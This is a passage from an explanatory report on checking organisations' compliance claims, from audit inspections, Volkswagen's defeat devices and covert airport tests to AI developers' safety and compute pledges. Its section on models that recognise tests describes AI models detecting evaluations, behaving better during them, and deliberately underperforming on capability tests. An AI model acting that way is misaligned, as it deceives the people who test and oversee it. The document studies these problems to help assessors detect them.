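Auditors don't always do this work properly. The PCAOB, which sets the audit standards, also inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. Its most serious category of finding, called Part I.A, means that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

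| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The two most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton were in how auditors tested estimates and how they tested the data or reports they used to check the accounts. The second resembles the problem with Larkfield's list, where an auditor tests items carefully but trusts their source without checking it.

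Rates are higher elsewhere in the profession. The PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025.

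These figures don't give the share of all audits that are deficient, because the PCAOB mostly picks audits it considers risky. They also don't measure how often auditors skip re-performance, since an auditor can fall short of the evidence standard in many ways. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

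The sudden improvement in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20% to 8% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that, if nothing had changed, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 tries. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The post suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

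Better audits and weaker inspections would both lower the published rates, so the rates alone can't show which is responsible. A back-check could help, by having a second team inspect a random sample of the same audits without knowing what the first team found. If the second team found many more deficiencies, weaker inspections would be the likelier explanation.

### The cars that passed in the laboratory

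Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can pass a test that anyone may repeat. To certify a car for sale in the United States, a driver runs it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. The fixed sequence makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. Another sign of the test is that the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still.

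In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

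Manufacturers have to retest the emissions of some cars after selling them, and the EPA retested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem with the Volkswagens (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The EPA knew that manufacturers might cheat. It had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen of using one in 1973.

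The discovery came from a small project by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. After reports that some European diesel cars passed their tests but polluted far more on the road, the ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesels in the United States. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

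For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues checked three diesel cars for fault codes and found none. They then put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

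One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The report identifies them only as Vehicles A and B, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit except on mountain roads, where it emitted about ten times the permitted amount.

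The same two Volkswagens also took the official test at a California state laboratory. Vehicle A averaged 0.022 grams per kilometre over two runs and Vehicle B averaged 0.016 over three, both well under the limit of about 0.043. On the road, Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory. Repeating the official test would only have strengthened the regulators' mistaken belief that the cars complied.

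Cold starts couldn't explain the difference. Cars usually emit more nitrogen oxides just after a cold start, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the emissions measured on the road.

Still, a gap between laboratory and road results doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The third car had a gap too, on hills, and Yacobucci notes that the ICCT had found other diesels that exceeded the limit in real driving, though nobody had accused their makers of using defeat devices. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, and in 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

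Contag, Li and colleagues write in *How They Did It* that defeat devices were possible because regulators used standardised procedures in the official tests and treated the car as a black box, measuring only its tailpipe emissions. Regulators could change either practice. The EPA announced within a week of its notice that it would screen for defeat devices. A white paper in ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes seven steps for looking for them by testing vehicles, without needing to read the car's software.

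### Testing a control while it is running

An assessor can also run a covert test, in which undercover testers create a case that should trigger the control and see whether it does. The testers know the right answer in advance, so there is no argument afterwards about whether the case was serious.

The best-known example is a series of tests of US airport checkpoints in 2015. Undercover testers for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to officials cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In one test, screeners searched a tester after he set off an alarm but missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

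Seventy tests are few for a system that screened 1.8 million passengers a day, but failure was so common that they are enough to suggest a low detection rate, probably between 1% and 12%, if they resembled a random sample. Nobody has published how the inspector general chose the cases, though, and the figure of 67 failures comes from a leak because the official results remain classified.

Accounts of the tests also differ on who carried them out, which affects how to interpret the 96% failure rate. The more authoritative account is *TSA* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general's own testimony to Congress, which describes tests at eight airports by auditors without special knowledge or training. Fishel and colleagues instead describe expert "Red Teams" at dozens of airports. A former TSA head had once called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures so well, so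 their success rate might be a poor guide to an ordinary attacker's. Roth's account makes the result worse, because his testers lacked that expertise. He told Congress that the equipment, the procedures and the staff had all failed, and that the results were consistent across the airports.

In repeat tests in 2017, screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source as saying that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

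A covert test stops working when staff recognise it. The TSA used local airport staff as testers in some of its covert tests and headquarters staff in others. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two, using about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from early 2018. Screeners at checkpoints caught more of the fake threats when local staff ran the tests. A screener told GAO that colleagues often knew about a local test because the testers used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during testing.

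The TSA's inspection office took more care. Its testers had detailed cover stories, notified the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word of the tests would spread.

Larkfield's assessor could test commitment 2 in the same way. She would run an agent that does something harmless but forbidden, such as trying to open files outside its permitted folder, and see whether the software raises an alert, the engineer understands it and somebody stops the agent. If this process fails in 10% of such cases, 20 planted cases have an 88% chance of exposing at least one failure. She should vary the agents and the timing so that engineers can't learn to recognize her tests. A few senior people would have to know about the test, in case the engineers responded by shutting down something important.

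A weakness can remain unfixed after testers find it. TSA inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process from 2015 onwards, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them. CNA reports that two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review in July and August 2026 but had not verified the company's fixes.

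### Repeating a developer's tests of its model

Larkfield's commitment 1 is to test each model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally and before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two ways for outsiders to check a developer's assessment. They can confirm it by re-running the developer's tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning, or they can test its robustness by investigating the same safety claim with their own methods.

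In the Volkswagen case, the California laboratory runs were a check for confirmation, and the drives around California were a check for robustness. In an invented example, Larkfield reports that its new model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, below its threshold of 20. To confirm the result, the assessor re-runs the tasks with the same instructions and gets 14, which is good evidence that Larkfield ran the test and reported it honestly. To check robustness, she writes her own tasks of similar difficulty and gives the model better tools and more attempts. It solves 31 of 100, so Larkfield's test had understated what the model could do.

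A re-run is still worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum lists several problems that replication can uncover, including programming errors in the original test, biased scoring and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. A re-run would also expose a developer that had invented its results, or that had run the test ten times and reported only the lowest score.

To re-run a test properly, though, the assessor needs the exact prompts and scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Developers may be unwilling to share some of this. She should also check that the model she tests is the one Larkfield releases. A fingerprint of the weights, computed the same way as the fingerprints of log entries, would let her do that without taking a copy of the weights.

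Models also give different answers on different runs. If a model has a 12% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will usually fall between 6 and 18. A re-run that scores 16 doesn't contradict a reported score of 12, but it is a reason to doubt that the model is comfortably below a threshold of 20.

METR's work includes both kinds of review. In August 2025 it ran its own tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how long a task the model could complete. It relied on OpenAI's assurances for facts it couldn't test from outside, such as some details of the training. Two months later it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers, and broadly agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was mainly judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. Such a review can find a bad argument but could miss an error in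 the underlying results, a limit the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges for reviews without hands-on testing.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model could pass a safety test the way the Volkswagens passed emissions tests, by detecting the test and behaving differently during it. With a model, this could happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it. Developers train models partly on situations that resemble tests, and a model may learn to behave well in those situations without learning to behave well elsewhere.

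Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. But the researchers asked directly, and a model that can answer the question may not think about it unprompted.

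Some models say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports on the model's testing, says the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behaviour test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This result matters more than the 13% figure because it suggests that recognising the test had improved the model's behaviour.

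By February 2026 the problem was interfering with outside reviews. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model very often said it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments.

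Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models recognise the test. Suppose 95% of safe models pass but only 20% of unsafe ones do, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If unsafe models recognise the test 60% of the time, and then pass as often as safe ones, their overall pass rate rises to 65% and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Re-running the test wouldn't restore the original ratio if the model recognises the same clues every time.

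Most of this evidence is about how models behave, whereas commitment 1 is about what they can do. A model would defeat a capability test by deliberately doing badly. An assessor can make that harder by training a copy of the model on similar tasks, rewarding it for success, and checking whether the copy's test score jumps. This method needs deep access to the model and could fail if the model resists the training.

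For behaviour, the closest equivalent to driving the car around California is to examine what Larkfield's agents did in their real work. The assessor could sample last month's sessions and compare them with how the same model behaved in the tests. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests. Finding no large difference would be weaker evidence that the tests are reliable, because ordinary work rarely gives an agent a chance to do serious harm.

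## Checking disclosures against operational records

Assessors can't check some claims by re-performing the work, but they can look for other evidence. For example, if Larkfield says it gave 10% of last year's computing power to safety research, an assessor can compare that claim with the computers' usage records, suppliers' bills, and engineers' disputes over who gets to use the computers.

The best records for checking a disclosure were made for another purpose, are held by somebody outside the company, or would be hard to falsify consistently. Managers at Upper Big Branch, for example, needed accurate internal reports to run the mine, regardless of what went into the official book. A number is much harder to falsify when it has to agree with invoices, payroll and an electricity meter than when it appears in only one document, because making them all match takes a lot of work and several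 accomplices.

A mismatch between two records can have innocent causes, so an assessor has to rule these out before treating the mismatch as a sign of paper compliance.

### Asking someone outside the company

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 both banks said the documents describing the accounts were false, and EY refused to sign the financial statements for 2019. Wirecard then admitted the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency within days.

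The Philippine banks could honestly have said that Wirecard wasn't a customer, because the accounts were supposedly in a trustee's name. But that wouldn't explain why the banks also denied issuing the paperwork, or why the Philippine central bank said the money didn't appear to have entered the country's financial system.

The Financial Times reported that EY went several years without asking a Singapore bank directly to confirm the balance of up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. But an auditor who gets a bank screenshot from the company is still relying on the company's own evidence.

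The PCAOB's revised standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, addresses this problem by requiring auditors to confirm cash held by a third party with that third party, or to get the information directly from a knowledgeable outside source. The auditor, not the company, must choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply. The standard took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It is a US rule, so it wouldn't have covered Wirecard's German audit, and it can't help if the third party takes part in the fraud.

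For an AI developer, the closest thing to a bank is the cloud company that rents it computers. Larkfield's assessor could ask the cloud company in writing how many hours of chip time it billed Larkfield for. The reply would be less independent if the cloud company owned part of Larkfield, as is common in the industry. If a developer used only its own data centres, there would be no cloud company to ask.

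### Comparing a report with an independent sensor

In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. The limits were strictest in "key regions", which were mostly populous and badly polluted. Monitors in the chimneys of large plants reported emissions to the government. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) found that the reported concentrations fell by about 14% after the limits tightened. They compared the reported concentrations with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air above the plants.

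The satellite readings broadly supported the plants' reports outside the key regions, but showed no matching fall in the key regions, where plants reported the largest cuts.

The mismatch could have several innocent explanations. A chimney monitor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in one plant's exhaust gas, while a satellite measures sulphur dioxide over a whole area, including pollution from steel mills and household stoves. A plant could also lower its concentration but run for more hours and emit the same total. The agreement outside the key regions shows that satellites can detect cuts of this kind, but key regions have more of the other sources, which could hide a real improvement. The mismatch is a good reason to inspect those plants, but it doesn't prove that any of them misreported.

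An electricity meter could serve the same purpose for Larkfield as the satellite. It would show whether the data centre was running at full power during a week when Larkfield said it had halted training. Full power wouldn't prove the statement false, because the meter can't show what the chips are computing, and a company that halted one training run might well use the same chips for another.

### Comparing two internal records

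Many US employers have to log serious work injuries, and they have reasons to keep the log short. A short log may keep inspectors away, and some managers' bonuses depend on it. But injuries also appear in clinic files, payroll records and perhaps workers' compensation claims.

Federal inspectors at OSHA audited worksites' injury logs by comparing them with medical and compensation records. According to a 2009 GAO report, they checked about 250 of roughly 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year. GAO criticised the audits because inspectors didn't always interview workers, and often arrived so long after the injuries that workers had left or forgotten the details.

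Rosenman and colleagues (2006) made the comparison on a larger scale by matching several sets of injury records from Michigan. They estimated that the national statistics, which rely on employers' logs, had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% when they included an estimate of cases that no system had recorded.

Much of a gap like this can have innocent causes. Compensation systems and injury logs use different definitions, the national survey leaves out some groups of workers, and a claim may succeed months after the employer has closed the year's log. To find out how much of the gap is concealment, an auditor has to match the records person by person and check whether each missing injury met the log's criteria.

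Two records can also agree because the same pressure distorted both, and then the second is no check on the first. An injury that needs only first aid usually doesn't have to go in the injury log. More than a third of the health practitioners GAO surveyed said that company officials or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury wouldn't have to be logged. If a practitioner gives in, the clinic's file and the log match, but both understate the injury.

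### Looking for patterns in the numbers

An assessor with only one set of records can still look for the patterns that falsification tends to leave. Chinese cities used to count a day as a "blue-sky day" if their air pollution index was 100 or lower, and the count affected how superiors judged local officials. If officials had reported honestly and done nothing special on borderline days, about as many days should have fallen just above 100 as just below. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) found a suspicious jump at 100 in about half the cities they studied.

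Reports can bunch just below a limit even when they are accurate. A city might close some factories on days when the index was heading for 102, and a power plant that pays for its own filters has a good reason to clean its smoke just enough to meet the limit. Ghanem and Zhang found that the suspicious reports were more common on days when a false figure would have been harder to spot. That points towards manipulation, because a city that was actually cutting its pollution would have no reason to favor those days.

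Missing data can follow a pattern too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied whether US local governments switched off pollution monitors when they expected bad air. They compared gaps in monitoring with public air-quality alerts, which local governments issue based on their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

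A test that wrongly flags 5% of honestly run monitors would flag about 65 out of 1,300 by chance. The researchers therefore used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests, and looked for clusters of flagged monitors instead of relying on single ones. Hot, still weather could also cause false flags, because it can raise pollution and break equipment on the same day.

Larkfield's assessor could use the same test on commitment 2, the monitoring of internal agents. Suppose the monitoring software is down for 2% of all hours, but was down for eight of the 50 hours when Larkfield ran its most capable agents with the fewest restrictions. The expected number is one, and if the hours were independent, the chance of eight or more would be less than 1 in 100,000. But the hours aren't independent, because one crash could easily last all night. Eight separate outages would be very suspicious,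 whereas one eight-hour outage might be bad luck, or an overload caused by the agents themselves.

This approach works poorly for Larkfield's dangerous-capability tests. Scores of 19, 18, 19 and 17 against a threshold of 20 look slightly suspicious, but four scores are too few for a statistical test. The assessor would do better to count how many times Larkfield ran each test before it reported a score.

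### Reconciling Larkfield's computing power

Commitment 4 promises 10% of Larkfield's computing power to safety research. Four kinds of record bear on it:

- Invoices from the cloud company, which show how many chip-hours Larkfield bought. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.
- Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, which show who ran each job, when, and on how many chips.
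- Project codes, which staff attach to jobs so that the finance department can charge the right budget.
- The jobs themselves, meaning the code and notes behind a sample of them.

Larkfield's annual statement reports that 10% of its computing power went to "safety". The assessor first checks the total with the cloud company, which confirms that it billed Larkfield for 200 million chip-hours. The scheduler's records account for 190 million and repair records account for the other 10 million, so Larkfield hasn't hidden any chips.

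She then adds up the jobs whose project codes Larkfield counts as safety:

| Work that Larkfield counts as safety | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments by safety researchers | 4 | 2% |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | 3 | 1.5% |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | 5 | 2.5% |
| Monitoring agents and filtering customers' requests | 8 | 4% |
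| Total | 20 | 10% |

Every number in the statement is correct, but only 2% of the computing power went to research by the safety researchers, the people the commitment seems to be about. Larkfield would have done most of the other work anyway, because SB 53 requires it to follow its framework's testing rules and few customers would buy a model that helped people make bombs.

Larkfield can reasonably reply that monitoring prevents harm, perhaps more than another research paper would, and that training a model to behave well is hard to separate from studying how to do it. But Larkfield promised research, and it chose the broad definition after it knew the totals. It should write down the definition before the year starts and name the activities it excludes. If it doesn't, the assessor can report the share under each definition and let readers choose.

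Larkfield has similar freedom in choosing the denominator. If it leaves out the 110 million chip-hours it spent serving customers, the safety researchers' share rises from 2% to about 4.4%. Counting hours also hides differences in chip speed. Suppose 50 million of the 200 million hours were on old chips, the new chips do three times as much work per hour, and the safety researchers got only old ones. Their 2% of the hours would then be 0.8% of the calculations.

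Project codes need a separate check because staff may use whichever code still has money in it. The assessor could randomly sample the four million research hours and check what the jobs did. If a quarter of the hours were ordinary product training, the share would fall from 2% to 1.5%.

A developer that counted monitoring as safety research could meet Larkfield's commitment without employing any safety researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power that models use when they run. If monitored inference took up half of a developer's computing power, monitoring at that rate would take up another 10%. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de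 alineación* made a similar leap, saying that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, though the article itself explains that OpenAI had not claimed this.

Developers evidently keep records detailed enough for this kind of reconciliation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its chip allocation changed in August after the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. In one week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips for that type of training, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum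 speed* concluded that the computing power had "moved rather than stopped".

OpenAI chose to publish those figures, and outsiders can check only whether they are consistent with each other. Still, a company that can break down its chips by model and week could presumably do the same for safety research.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team the company's chief research bet but said that many other teams would contribute.

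OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

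Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their accounts harder to weigh. They had a good reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticised the company. The sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it began. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

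In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to deliver the 20% and, if it wasn't going to, what percentage safety research was getting. Senator Schatz's office published their letter. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise "over multiple years", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same in a post that NDTV reproduced, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company".

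The former staff and the company could both be telling the truth, because the pledge left three things open.

The 2023 announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, and it described OpenAI's work on the safety of current products as additional. Altman's 2024 wording could cover both kinds of safety work, so filtering ChatGPT conversations might count towards the 20%, much as it does at Larkfield.

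The total is also ambiguous. "Secured to date" meant the computing power OpenAI had arranged by July 2023. In August 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described the pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources, without the date. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

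One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have given the team 1% and still claimed to be on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most forgiving reading, nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

There is therefore strong evidence that the team at the centre of the announcement didn't get what it expected, but only weak evidence about whether OpenAI will meet the literal terms. An assessor could settle most of this with records that OpenAI presumably has. Contracts signed by July 2023 would establish the total, and the scheduler's logs would show how much of it each project used. The rejected requests for extra chips would be especially useful because researchers wrote them to get chips, not to persuade an auditor. A large number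 of rejections would make it hard to believe that the company was trying to use the full amount it had promised.

### Checking whether the tests came first

Dates are easier to check than percentages because they need fewer definitions. Larkfield's commitment 1 requires the capability tests before internal use and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a comparable claim, that a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public.

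Suppose Larkfield publishes a test report dated 16 March for a model it releases on 30 March. The order looks right. The assessor then collects the dates from the systems that did the work:

| Date | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Training ends | Fingerprint of the weights, version A |
| 5 March | An employee first uses the model | Log of requests to the model |
| 9–14 March | Capability tests run on version A | Scheduler |
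| 16 March | An executive signs the report | Approval system |
| 24 March | Larkfield updates the weights | Fingerprint of the weights, version B |
| 30 March | Customers get version B | Public announcement |

Employees used the model for 11 days before anyone approved it, and Larkfield released a version it hadn't tested. The report contains no false statements, and a reader with only the report would have found nothing wrong.

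Again, there may be innocent explanations. The requests on 5 March could have been part of the testing, so the assessor should check whose accounts made them and for what work. The update on 24 March might have fixed a minor formatting problem, in which case someone should have recorded at the time why it didn't need new tests. Clocks on different systems can differ by minutes, so they are very unlikely to explain a gap of 11 days.

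The same records give some idea of how serious the tests were. An assessor might find that Larkfield used 4,000 chip-hours to test its previous model and 40 to test this one, or that the executive approved a 90-page report six minutes after receiving it. Neither finding is conclusive, since the tests may have become more efficient and the executive may have read drafts, but the assessor can then ask whether that happened.

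Outsiders can check very little of this. They know when a model came out and when the developer published its report, but the dates of internal use are recorded only in the company's systems. Larkfield could also falsify those dates, although it would have to change several systems consistently, and the tamper-evident logs described earlier would make that much harder.

### What public documents can show

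Most attempts to check AI developers' promises have had to rely on published material. The largest such study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), covers 16 companies that made eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024.

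The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company protects its weights. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and apart from the promise on public reporting, none of the companies had promised to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. They argue that companies which make promises in public should be willing to account for them in public. That is a fair argument for disclosure, but the scores still don't measure conduct.

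High scores, by contrast, can overstate what a company has done. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company advances AI safety research. A company could presumably satisfy it by publishing some research, however little computing power its researchers had. The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023, while, according to Kahn's sources, executives were turning down its requests for chips.

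Asking the companies directly, which auditors call inquiry, adds little evidence. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reporters asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and rated the progress on testing as good. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, reviewed the replies and said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the promises. He also wanted evidence that the steps had worked.

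Newer scorecards have the same limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index using public information and a voluntary questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more explicit that it measures disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the companies and questions had both changed, so the fall is hard to interpret.

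These scorecards can still catch some failures. Public documents are enough to show that a company hasn't published a safety framework it promised. They can also expose contradictions, such as a release date earlier than the safety report's, or a promise that loses a qualifying phrase from one year to the next.

More detailed disclosures don't necessarily help. OpenAI recently published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to help set limits on AI systems' capabilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator that relied on them would be accepting unverified evidence, as EY did with the screenshots.

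Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to a company's non-public records, including those showing how it allocates computing power. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

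OpenAI agreed to some access of this kind in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company's description of what they may see, which includes source code, training data, test data and monitoring systems. That could be enough to check whether tests came before internal use. The description doesn't mention computing budgets or the scheduler's accounts, which an assessor would need to check the 20% pledge.

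## Staff interviews and whistleblowers

Staff often know things that no system records, such as which rules everyone ignores and who lost an argument. Larkfield's scheduler can show that a safety test used 40 chip-hours, but not that the head of testing asked for 4,000 and her manager refused over lunch. Staff can also be mistaken, loyal or frightened, and auditors rank inquiry as the weakest kind of evidence. An assessor can make it much stronger by controlling who takes part, where they talk and what she does with the answers.

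### How an interview becomes evidence

The assessor chooses whom to interview. She takes the staff list from payroll, picks some people because of their jobs and others at random, and includes the night shift, contractors and a few people who recently left. She also interviews some people she doesn't expect to learn much from, so that management can't work out from her appointments who told her about a problem.

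The assessor talks to each person without a manager or company lawyer present, and gives everyone about the same time so that a long meeting doesn't attract attention. She then asks people to show her their work. A duty engineer who has read the monitoring policy can recite it, but if she asks him to handle that morning's first alert while she watches, he may not be able to open the record of what the agent did.

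Next, she puts the same question to people of different ranks. Suppose the head of safety says that engineers can suspend any agent, their manager says they should phone him first, and an engineer says he has never suspended one and isn't sure he's allowed to. All three may be sincere, but they have described three different controls. If all three answer in the same words, they may have had good training, or someone may have coached them.

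Finally, the assessor looks for a record to support each claim. The engineer says he asked in May for permission to suspend agents and never got a reply. If she finds the request in the ticket system, she can report it without relying on his word or revealing that he told her.

The random-looks formula also applies to interviews. If one employee in ten knows about a skipped test, 20 random interviews have an 88% chance of including somebody who knows. If each of those people has only a 50% chance of mentioning it, the chance of hearing about the test falls to 64%. If Larkfield chooses the 20 and leaves out everyone who knows, the chance is zero. Random selection works poorly when very few people know. If only three employees in a thousand do, 20 random interviews have about a 6% chance of reaching one, so the assessor should instead interview the people who ran and approved the tests.

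Section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets US workplace-safety inspectors question any employer, manager or employee privately. The employer can't insist on sitting in when an inspector talks to an ordinary worker, though the worker may refuse to talk unless the safety agency, OSHA, issues a subpoena. The act also bans retaliation, but a worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the government can sue the employer under that ban.

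### Coached and frightened workers

Factory auditors have learned that interviews are worth little when managers control them. For *Looking for a Quick Fix* (2005), the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, drew on interviews with 670 workers at 40 factories in eight countries. Workers said managers told them what to say to auditors and sometimes warned that the factory would lose orders if they told the truth. The report describes how managers coach workers, but it can't show how common coaching is, because the campaign wanted to show that auditing was failing and didn't choose factories at random.

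For *Monitoring the Monitors* (2000), Dara O'Rourke watched PricewaterhouseCoopers auditors inspect factories in China and Korea. The auditors relied heavily on managers for information and missed hazardous chemicals, breaches of wage and overtime law, and timecards that looked false. He and many labour groups recommended interviewing workers away from the factory, where supervisors can't see who is being interviewed.

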